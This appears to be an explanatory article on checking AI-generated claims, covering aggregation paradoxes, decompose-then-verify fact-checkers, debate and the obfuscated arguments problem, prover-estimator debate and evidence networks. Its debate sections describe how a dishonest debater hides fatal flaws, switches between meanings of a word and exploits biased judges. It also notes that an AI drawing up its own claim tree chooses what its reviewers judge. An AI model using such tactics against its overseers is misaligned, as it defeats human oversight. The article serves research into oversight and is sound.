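The table shows why for three people. Two of them accept A, two accept B, and two accept "A and B are not both true". Under the conditions, the procedure has to treat these three statements alike. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because the group must then hold that A is false, that B is false and that both are true. Majority voting still gives a consistent result if the reviewers' opinions are similar enough, and the theorem doesn't imply that most votes end in contradiction.

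Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no votes doesn't avoid the problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a similar theorem, under somewhat different conditions, that also covers estimates. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the median estimates of €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion are not, because the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also gives inconsistent figures.

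A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. It could let one person decide, or leave a statement undecided unless everyone agrees. Ought's best settings came close to requiring unanimity. List shows that requiring unanimity is good at keeping out false claims but gets worse at accepting true ones as the group grows. Ought's results show the same pattern.

Most schemes for checking AI claims by parts give up the third condition instead. They take votes only on the parts and derive the verdict on the root claim from those votes. The verdict is always consistent with the votes on the parts, but most reviewers may disagree with it. These schemes also give reviewers a reason to misreport their opinions. Ben, for example, believes A but thinks the report should fail. If he votes against A, both A and the report fail.

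The result also depends on which statements count as the parts. If Ana, Ben and Carla had voted on A and on the whole argument, they would have accepted A and rejected the argument. They would then have had to conclude that B is false, although two of them believe it. An AI system that draws up its own claim tree chooses which statements its reviewers judge.

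## What is lost when an AI's text is split into single facts?

Splitting a text into single facts discards whatever the text conveys by joining them, such as which person a fact is about, what happened first and what caused what. Automated fact-checkers for AI writing do this routinely. A program chooses the parts, and a language model usually judges them. Researchers call the procedure *decompose-then-verify*:

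1. A model splits the text into short factual statements.
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. A search program finds passages in a source such as Wikipedia, and a model judges whether they support the statement.
4. The program reports the share of statements that passed, or rejects the text if any statement failed.

The procedure became standard with FActScore in 2023, and later systems added the second step. Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4, so they also built an automated version. Its scores differed from the human ones by less than 2 percentage points. They used it on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

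### True facts in a false text

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share a name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but 1936 is when a swimmer was born and 1970 is when a man known for American football died. FActScore gives this biography 100%, although the person it describes never existed.

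Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same person and checks each group against a single person's page. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 (13B) | 91.9% | 83.2% |

FActScore ranks Llama above Tulu, but D-FActScore reverses the order. Llama was good at copying sentences from its sources, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. The gaps would be smaller for ordinary biographies, since Chiang and Lee deliberately picked ambiguous names. All three models date from 2023. An automated version of D-FActScore detected only about half of the drop in Llama's score.

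True events can also mislead if they appear in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy then goes out with John. A retelling that reports the same events but puts the outing first makes it look as if Amy provoked the violence.

They built 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes, with several reordered versions of each summary. They measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, the small model that did FActScore's checking, reached 64.2% when it judged each summary as a whole. Reading the whole text therefore helped, but the model still missed many of the reorderings.

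Zheng and colleagues also designed DoveScore, a checker that takes the order of events into account, which reached 65.3%. It lists the events in the text, checks each one, and compares their order with the source. It then lowers the score by the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. Ten events form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the score by only about 2%, even if the swap turns a cause into an effect. This may be why, on the summaries with the fewest changes, DoveScore reached 57.9%, slightly below the best whole-text judge's 59.2%.

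### Causes, qualifiers and context

Chiang and Lee mention another kind of error that they did not measure. A text might say that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and the "because" is nonsense, but it disappears when a program separates the facts. Losing a few such words may not matter much in a biography, but a reviewer needs them to check the reasoning in an argument.

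Qualifiers are easier to preserve. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a program keeps only "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that counts the overseas departments will seem to contradict it. If it keeps everything in one statement, a wrong year makes the whole statement fail. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the main fact as labelled qualifiers, checks them together and scores them separately. When splitting a long answer, it also gives the model the user's question and the preceding passage, so the model can work out what a phrase like "the policy" refers to.

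On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for two other methods. The improvement is small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the qualifiers from the effect of the question and surrounding text.

Readers often can't tell from a statement alone whether it has lost something important. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear. But a search might show that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject a claim that was true in its original context.

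They therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. For each claim, a model writes a second version with all the missing context, and the checker searches for evidence on both. The two versions received different verdicts in 11.5% of cases with their own method, Claimify, and in 12% to 13% with three other methods. Some of these differences may be due to chance in the search results. In another 8% to 10% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original claim did not support the version with added context. For example, a sentence calling Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies might be shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a Miller who designs buildings would seem to confirm.

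Claimify also looks for sentences with more than one meaning. In one example, John talks about how executives supported him during his career, and the sentence ends with "highlighting the importance of mentorship". It is unclear whether John praised mentorship or the writer added that point. If the context doesn't settle this, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. This helps keep its claims faithful to the text: 99% of them followed from it, compared with 89% to 99% for the other methods. But it also leaves the sentence unchecked, including any clear parts. A reviewer of an AI's report should count such sentences as unresolved, because otherwise vague writing would go unchecked.

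Splitting can also lose simpler things, such as names, dates and numbers. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) checks whether each of these survives in at least one part of the split sentence. In the worst case, on news text, only 82% did. Even 100% would not guarantee that each part can be checked alone. If a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes one claim about Einstein's theory and another that "he" won the Nobel Prize, his name survives, but the second claim doesn't identify who won.

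Splitting errors may be rarer and less harmful in other material. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 passages and found splitting problems in 11. Correcting these changed the scores only slightly. But better splitting would not have exposed the false Dick Hanley or the reordered story about Amy, because each fact there was faithfully extracted from the text.

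### How finely to split

Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim about each state, and show that one could keep splitting down to "California exists". Trivial claims like this nearly always pass, so they raise the score without making the text more accurate.

The best size of statement to check also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that one model was most confident when judging single facts, and another when judging statements that combined four. They trained a small program to decide, statement by statement, whether to split further, and rewarded it whenever the checker became more confident. This *dynamic decomposition* raised confidence by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.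 It also raised accuracy by 0.12 on claims written by PerplexityAI, a search-based system.

The results were much less encouraging on ChatGPT's claims. For statements that combined four facts, dynamic decomposition gave the highest confidence of the five methods compared and the lowest accuracy. When the checker could look up evidence, it was right 65% of the time with dynamic decomposition and 81% to 89% of the time with the other methods. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the checker being too weak for such complex claims. A splitter trained to raise a checker's confidence can also make it confident in wrong verdicts.

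Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a splitter on the correctness of the final verdict and the quality of the parts. Before splitting a sentence, the splitter lists the links in it, such as causes, time order and who said what, and then tries to keep them in the parts. They measured the verdicts by *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results.

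| Method | Average number of parts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's splitting instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8% |

A moderate number of parts worked best here, but listing the links doesn't explain the gain. With the same instructions and no training, the model scored about 69.2%, slightly below the 69.8% of an earlier splitter that didn't list the links.

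### Where splitting helped and where it hurt

Splitting is most useful when different parts of a claim need different evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each part came with its own matching evidence, but the gain almost vanished when the checker received the same evidence for every part. On another dataset, unreliable parts without evidence of their own lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07.

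Splitting seems suited to claims that compare several numbers, because each number may need a separate search. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved macro-F1 on numerical claims by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims into sub-questions made checking worse. In the 2025 experiment, the model reasoned about each claim several times, and its attempts already covered different aspects of the claim. Some of the sub-questions concerned side issues and misdirected its reasoning.

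Splitting a claim helps less when the checker already has all the evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues tested short claims with evidence supplied and found that TriQua was more accurate than two other splitting methods, but less accurate than judging the claim whole. For one model, F1 was 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with TriQua. For a smaller model, it was 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with TriQua. The main reason is the weakest-link rule, which rejects a true claim if the checker wrongly fails any part of it. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments, because many of the errors that Liu and colleagues examined involved doubtful labels in the dataset.

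A checker can also split a claim while still considering it as a whole. In *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), one model divides the claim, finds evidence for each part and reaches a verdict in a single course of reasoning. This raised the accuracy of four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Four ordinary models gained about half as much overall, and on summaries they lost between 0.4 and 7.2 points. The stronger models benefited more here, whereas Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which splitting hurt strong checkers. One likely reason for the difference is that CLATTER's model still has access to the full claim when it judges each part.

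### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Most facts in a biography do not follow from one another. Min and colleagues did find more errors towards the end of the text, probably in part because early mistakes lead to later ones. In a chain of reasoning, by contrast, nearly every step depends on earlier ones. A checker that scores each step alone may approve a true statement that the AI derived from a false one, or reject a step but accept later steps that depend on it.

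*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows the second problem with a geometry question. A model calculates the slope of a line in two ways and sets the results equal to find an unknown coordinate. A filter that scores each step separately deletes the second calculation but keeps the line that begins "Setting these equal", so a reader can't tell what "these" refers to.

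They call an answer *coherently factual* if each step follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. Their filter keeps track of these relations:

1. A model splits the answer into steps and draws a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it.
2. The program generates five other answers to the same question. A step that rarely appears in them counts as risky. One version of the score also considers how risky the later steps that depend on it are.
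3. The program deletes every step above a risk limit, and every step that depends on a deleted one.
4. It sets the limit using answers that people have already checked, so that a chosen share of filtered answers, such as 90%, should contain no errors at all.

The guarantee in the last step holds on average for new questions of the same kind as the checked ones. It applies to whole answers, so it is stricter than a FActScore of 90%, which allows one false fact in ten.

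On competition mathematics problems, the filter met the 90% target and kept almost 80% of the steps. The filter without a graph fell short of its targets when people judged answers by the stricter definition. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried treating each answer as a chain in which every step depends on the one before. This kept fewer steps for most targets, because one doubtful step removes everything after it, including steps that don't depend on it.

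The model was then given back its filtered answers and asked to fill in the gaps. Without filtering, 28% of its answers had been wrong.

| Target share of error-free answers | Wrong after filtering with the graph | Wrong after scoring steps separately |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 11% | 17% |
| 85% | 14% | 19% |

The graph helped most at the strictest target, where the filter deletes the most steps. But a filtered answer can be error-free and still incomplete. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers still contained the correct final answer, with or without the graph. An answer without its conclusion is of limited use to a reviewer who has to accept or reject a root claim.

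The method also relies on a model to draw the graph. GPT-4o struggled with long answers, and for FActScore's biographies it produced nonsensical graphs in which some facts depended on each other in circles. Even an accurate graph includes only what the text states. In the invented hospital report, sub-claims A and B both depend on the server's clock, but the graph would show this only if the AI system had mentioned the clock.

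Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that if a step follows from some facts, it still follows when further true facts are added. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph for scientific text, makes the same assumption. It is safe for a mathematical proof, but a conclusion drawn from evidence about the world can stop following when new facts are added. For example, the hospital's log seems to establish that the update came before the outage, but it no longer does once we add the fact that the server had lost its time synchronisation.

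## Can a long argument be wrong although no step looks wrong?

A long argument can contain a fatal error even though each step, on its own, is almost certainly right. Irving and colleagues designed debate for arguments too long to check in full, on the assumption that an opponent would point the judge to the error. But the opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to this problem among the things researchers still need before debate can reliably train AI systems to behave as intended.

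### The physics debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a test of debate that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem well stood in for capable AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. A judge who knew less physics then had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

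In the first debates, the debaters freely exchanged short messages. This didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak part of the case. So the team split the debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four sub-claims and objected to the other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

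Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. In a puzzle about an iceberg, "the iceberg" could mean the ice with or without its trapped air, and the dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which sub-claim was being challenged. The team addressed this with *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which sub-claim is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. Human debaters had to imitate this, for example by going back and replaying part of the debate.

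These changes did not remove the problem of hidden errors. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often present an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying, and there was no easier way to find the flaw than to check every step. They published examples but no success rate. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the problem arises in ordinary language, but weak evidence about how common it is.

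### Why the honest debater can't say where the flaw is

An expert often reaches an answer by different reasoning from the opponent's. A physicist may know from experience with similar problems that a conclusion is wrong, but not know which of the argument's many small steps, all worded for a layperson, is false. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson can check.

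Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below a certain value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but she can't say which without making progress towards finding the factors, which is much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would make a real debate fail, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why nobody can find the error. They saw no comparable way to expose the physics arguments.

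Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps being true, and exactly one is false. Neither debater has any idea which one. If the judge asks the honest debater about any one step, she can only say that it is 99% likely to be true. The judge examines the step and, 99 times out of 100, finds nothing wrong with it.

Now suppose the argument is sound and the honest debater presents it. Her opponent insists that it contains a mistake, though he can't say where, and gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. The judge examines a step and again finds nothing wrong.

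| | One unknown flaw | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's probability for each step | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that a randomly chosen step is true | 99% | 100% |
| Chance that the whole argument holds | 0% | 100% |

Checking one step barely helps a judge tell the two cases apart. If she starts out thinking them equally likely, she has to find 95 of the 100 steps true before she can be 95% sure the argument is sound. She also has to judge the steps very precisely. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano set out in part, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

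If debaters estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps are true, multiplying the estimates gives the correct probability for the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano's rules require estimates of this kind. In the flawed argument, the honest debater would give 99% for the first step, 98% for the 51st, 90% for the 91st and 0% for the last, because if the other 99 are true, the last must be false. The product is correctly zero, but the 0% comes entirely from the debater's knowledge that the conclusion is false. A judge who examines the last step itself will very probably find that it is true.

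### Which guarantee fails

Researchers want two guarantees from a debate. *Completeness* means that an honest debater can get a true claim accepted, and *soundness* means that a dishonest debater can't get a false one accepted. Obfuscated arguments make it difficult to have both. Under the 2019 rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, which let false claims through. A judge could easily reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, but she would then reject many true claims too, because flawed arguments are hard to tell apart from good ones. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), wrote that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem for this reason.

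Amplification has the same weakness. A question can be split into sub-questions, some of which the model can't answer, and this is the counterpart of an obfuscated argument. The resulting tree of sub-questions can lead to a wrong answer and still look like a sound one unless someone works through all of it. Amplification also has no opponent to warn the person at the top that something is wrong.

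One proposed remedy was to test whether a debater could know what it claims to know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a test in which the challenger gives a fresh copy of the opponent a similar problem whose answer the challenger already knows. In the factoring example, the challenger would multiply two primes of its own and ask the copy where the factors lie. If the copy can't answer, the opponent's confidence about the original number was unfounded. But for some problems nobody can produce solved examples that look like the real ones, and according to the post's discussion, the researchers had no useful definition of "similar".

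### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two AI systems. The *prover* (Alice) defends an answer. The challenger, called the *estimator* (Bob), only has to say how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice says whether the root claim is true, and Bob gives a probability for it.
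2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one his new figures imply. Alice gains points if they differ in the direction she predicted and loses points if they differ in the other direction. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.
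5. Alice chooses the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the process repeats with that sub-claim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining small claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

The flawed 100-step argument shows how this helps. Suppose Alice presents it as ten blocks of ten steps. Bob gives the root claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one block is wrong, so each block has a 90% chance of being right. When Alice picks a block, he gives each step in it a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't find a step on which he is badly wrong. If she bets that a step is more likely to be right than he says, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

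The theorem guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least a certain positive reward by being honest, however clever Bob is. Soundness means that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Alice therefore does best to answer truthfully, but the guarantee applies on average over many questions, not to each answer.

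Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's. The proven upper bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 8 for every part in a split, which comes to 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob wherever Alice could distinguish his probabilities from the truth. That requires already knowing the truth, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

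### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the verdict on the whole has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Highest chance that it fails if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong |
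|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support the claim: 60 of 90 do | 15 | 4 | 4% |
| Most papers support the claim: 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 100 steps must be true | 1 | 100 | 100% |

In the first row, 0.6 of the 60 supporting papers are wrong on average. The majority disappears only if at least 15 are wrong, which can happen at most 0.6/15, or 4%, of the time. In the last row, a single error is enough to make the argument fail, and if no two errors ever occur together, it always fails.

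Without stability, a dishonest Bob could defeat a sound argument. He could assign 0% probability to a true root claim and 99% to each of its 100 steps, and Alice could never show that he was off by more than one percentage point on any step. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the flawed argument, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose safety over usefulness. They suggest that future methods could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, where everything depends on every step, and keep debate for evidence that can tolerate some errors.

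The original 2025 proof defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses each part's overall probability instead.

### Objections and replies

Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think the result should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. She thought that the protocol does not solve the examples from the 2020 experiments and that "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title is a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract now refers to mitigating the problem. Barnes also acknowledged that her own debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. The theorem does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments, which is an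 empirical question.

A reader, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have the same knowledge and similar computing power, for instance because they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer holds. This is a serious restriction, but developers can meet it in training by using one model for both roles.

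Charlie Steiner objected that if human judges consistently rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable, Alice can choose sub-claims that exploit this. Bob then loses whether he contradicts the judge or agrees with the judge and becomes inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. He described debate as a faster way to carry out a very large human evaluation, so biased judgements that would spoil the full evaluation can also spoil the debate. Some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias, but he expected the problem to matter for AI safety research in particular, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

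### What the 2026 work adds

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training language models with prover-estimator debate. Small open models debated whether an answer to a question about a long passage was correct, and stronger models judged the final sub-claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Models three and eight times as large did no better. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way this kind of training works. The models' weakness seems at least as good an explanation, since in a sample debate the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they should have supported. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments.

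*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* advances the theory further by removing Bob's need to estimate probabilities. He either shows that Alice's split is too sensitive to single errors, which makes her lose, or picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. Suppose Alice says that most papers support a claim and counts 60 of 90 in its favour, when there is no majority for it. At least 15 of her 60 papers then don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of those. If each sub-claim splits in the same way over three levels, the full tree ends in 729,000 small claims. But a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false root claim, so about 190 debates expose it with 95% probability. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator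 debate offers.

The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them. For a 100-step argument in which every step must be true and needs its own judgement, any method that gives the right verdict at least 90% of the time, whether the argument is sound or flawed, needs at least 80 judgements. Better debate rules alone can't remove this limit, but the paper leaves open whether Bob's own knowledge of the subject could help.

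*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI system that proves its answer to the judge. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, this method also needs special conditions, such as a conclusion that survives errors in a small share of the judgements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, one side may have selected and framed truthful evidence to influence the judge's later decisions.

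Practical use is much less advanced. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI feedback, leaves to future work the tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, although oversight would be most valuable there. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such oversight protocols in production.

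### Evidence that is uncertain and correlated

None of these protocols can yet handle evidence like the ten safety papers that share an assumption. Barnes and Christiano's rules did include a way to score uncertain claims, but it doesn't help anyone find a hidden flaw. It scores debaters on how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true, with a heavy penalty for misplaced confidence. The penalty is needed because a debater who says 99.99% when the right probability is 98% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time.

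Prover-estimator debate allows for dependence between errors. Bob can state that several sub-claims are likely to fail together, and the stability limit holds however the errors are related. But the limit is useful only when each sub-claim is unlikely to be wrong. If each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong, a ρ of 4 guarantees only that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 80%.

The theory also assumes that every sub-claim has a definite answer, which an honest Alice knows, and that a fixed rule turns those answers into the right verdict. Bob uses probabilities only because he does not know the answers. In a safety assessment, even an honest Alice may have only probabilities. A rule such as majority vote would also give the wrong verdict on the ten papers if their shared theory were mistaken.

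Alice could make the shared theory a separate sub-claim, so that the debate can examine it directly. In the example with 60 of 90 papers, also requiring the theory to be true raises ρ only from 4 to 5, so the argument stays fairly stable. But she has to know that the papers share the theory, and if the best anyone can say is that it is 80% likely, she can't give the definite answer that the protocol requires.

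Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, for the original version, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. Anyone who uses this result needs reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

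## How do evidence networks record what depends on what?

An evidence network is a diagram that can link one item of evidence to every claim it affects. A claim tree puts each item under a single claim, so the server log in the invented hospital report appears twice, once under A (the outage began after the update) and once under B (the update changed the component that failed). The tree doesn't show that both copies depend on the same clock. A network shows the clock once, with arrows to A and B.

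### Wigmore's charts

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, introduced his chart method in 1913. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum (1999) says he believes Wigmore was the first to study how to build and analyse evidence networks. A lawyer using the method writes a *key list* of numbered statements covering the evidence, the final conclusion and the steps in between, then draws a chart of how they bear on one another. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) describes the symbols. Squares stand for testimony, circles stand for most other facts, and upward arrows lead from reasons to conclusions. Triangles at the side hold *explanations*, which are objections that would weaken a conclusion, and the replies to them.

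One of the charts covers the trial of Umilian for the murder of Jedrusik. The prosecution argued that Umilian wanted revenge because Jedrusik had tried to stop his wedding by writing to the priest that Umilian already had a family abroad. The chart includes the objection that the wedding went ahead, so the anger should have faded. It also includes two replies, that the men still met every day and that jealousy over the wife probably continued. A claim tree that contains only support has no place for the objection or the replies.

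Wigmore also included *ancillary evidence*, which affects how much another item proves. If a robbery case depends on an eyewitness, for example, the witness's eye test matters even though it can't show who committed the robbery. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items of evidence about Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921. They classed 231 of the items, more than half, as ancillary.

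The top of a legal chart is easy to draw because the law lists what the prosecution must prove. Schum knows of no other field with such a list, and an AI's claim about the cause of an outage doesn't come with one. Wigmore also had no method for combining the strengths he marked on his arrows. Goodwin explains that Wigmore meant the chart to show how a person actually reasons from the evidence, not what that person ought to believe. Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022) report that charting methods are still hard to put into practice and don't reliably prevent biased judgments.

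### Chains and combinations

Schum spent decades working out the probabilities that Wigmore had omitted. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin separated testimony about an event from the event itself. If a witness says that the defendant's car was at the scene, the court has to reason from the testimony to the car's presence, from the car's presence to the defendant's, and from the defendant's presence to his guilt, and it can doubt each step.

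Di Bello (2026), in *Events and Identity in Probabilistic Models of Legal Evidence*, gives a formula for how much evidence of presence supports guilt:

likelihood ratio for guilt = (L × a + 1 − a) / (L × b + 1 − b).

L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence for the defendant's presence, a is the probability that he was there if he is guilty, and b is the probability that he was there if he is innocent. Suppose that L is 15, a guilty defendant must have been there, and an innocent one would have been there 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for guilt is then 15/2.4, or about 6. Raising L to 1,000 raises this ratio only to 9.9. However reliable the witness is, the ratio can't exceed a/b, which is 10, because presence is only limited evidence of guilt. A reviewer who checks only whether the witness is reliable will therefore overrate the evidence.

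Schum and Martin also classified the ways items of evidence combine. Two witnesses may report the same event, or contradict each other. One may say that the defendant was at the scene and another that she found his coat there. The coat then adds little if the court already believes the first witness. An item can also make a later one more valuable. Schum found that a very small change in one probability could sometimes drastically change the strength of the evidence. As the combinations grew more complex, deriving a separate formula for each became unmanageable.

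### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network replaces these separate formulas with one general method. It has two components:

- a diagram in which each variable is a *node* and arrows show which variables depend directly on which, with no path of arrows leading back to its starting point;
- a table for each node, giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

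The arrows usually run from cause to effect, for example from guilt to a blood match, whereas Wigmore's run from evidence to conclusion. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of the matching entries in the tables:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents).

This is the rule of judging each step assuming the earlier ones hold, except that each variable's probability depends only on the values of its parents. Once those values are known, the other earlier variables don't change it.

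The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder suspect who has a 1% probability of guilt before any evidence. His blood type matches a stain at the scene. A match is certain if he is the murderer and has a 6.3% probability if he is not. A witness may also report seeing him nearby, which has a 70% probability if he is the murderer and 40% if he is not. The network has an arrow from guilt to the blood match and another from guilt to the witness's report.

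| Evidence | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Blood matches, nothing known about the witness | 0.138 |
| Blood matches, witness did not see him | 0.074 |
| Blood matches, witness saw him | 0.219 |

The last figure is easy to check by hand. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.063, or about 16, for the blood and 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, for the witness. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives 0.28 to 1, a probability of about 22%. Both pieces of evidence make the suspect's guilt more likely, but he is still probably innocent, because the starting odds were low and the witness would often place an innocent man near the scene.

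The missing arrow between the blood and the witness is also a claim. It means that once we know whether the suspect is guilty, the blood match doesn't help us predict what the witness will say. If the police had told her about the match before she gave her statement, the claim would be false and the diagram would need another arrow. A reviewer can raise that objection by looking at the diagram, without questioning any of the numbers.

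### Three reusable patterns

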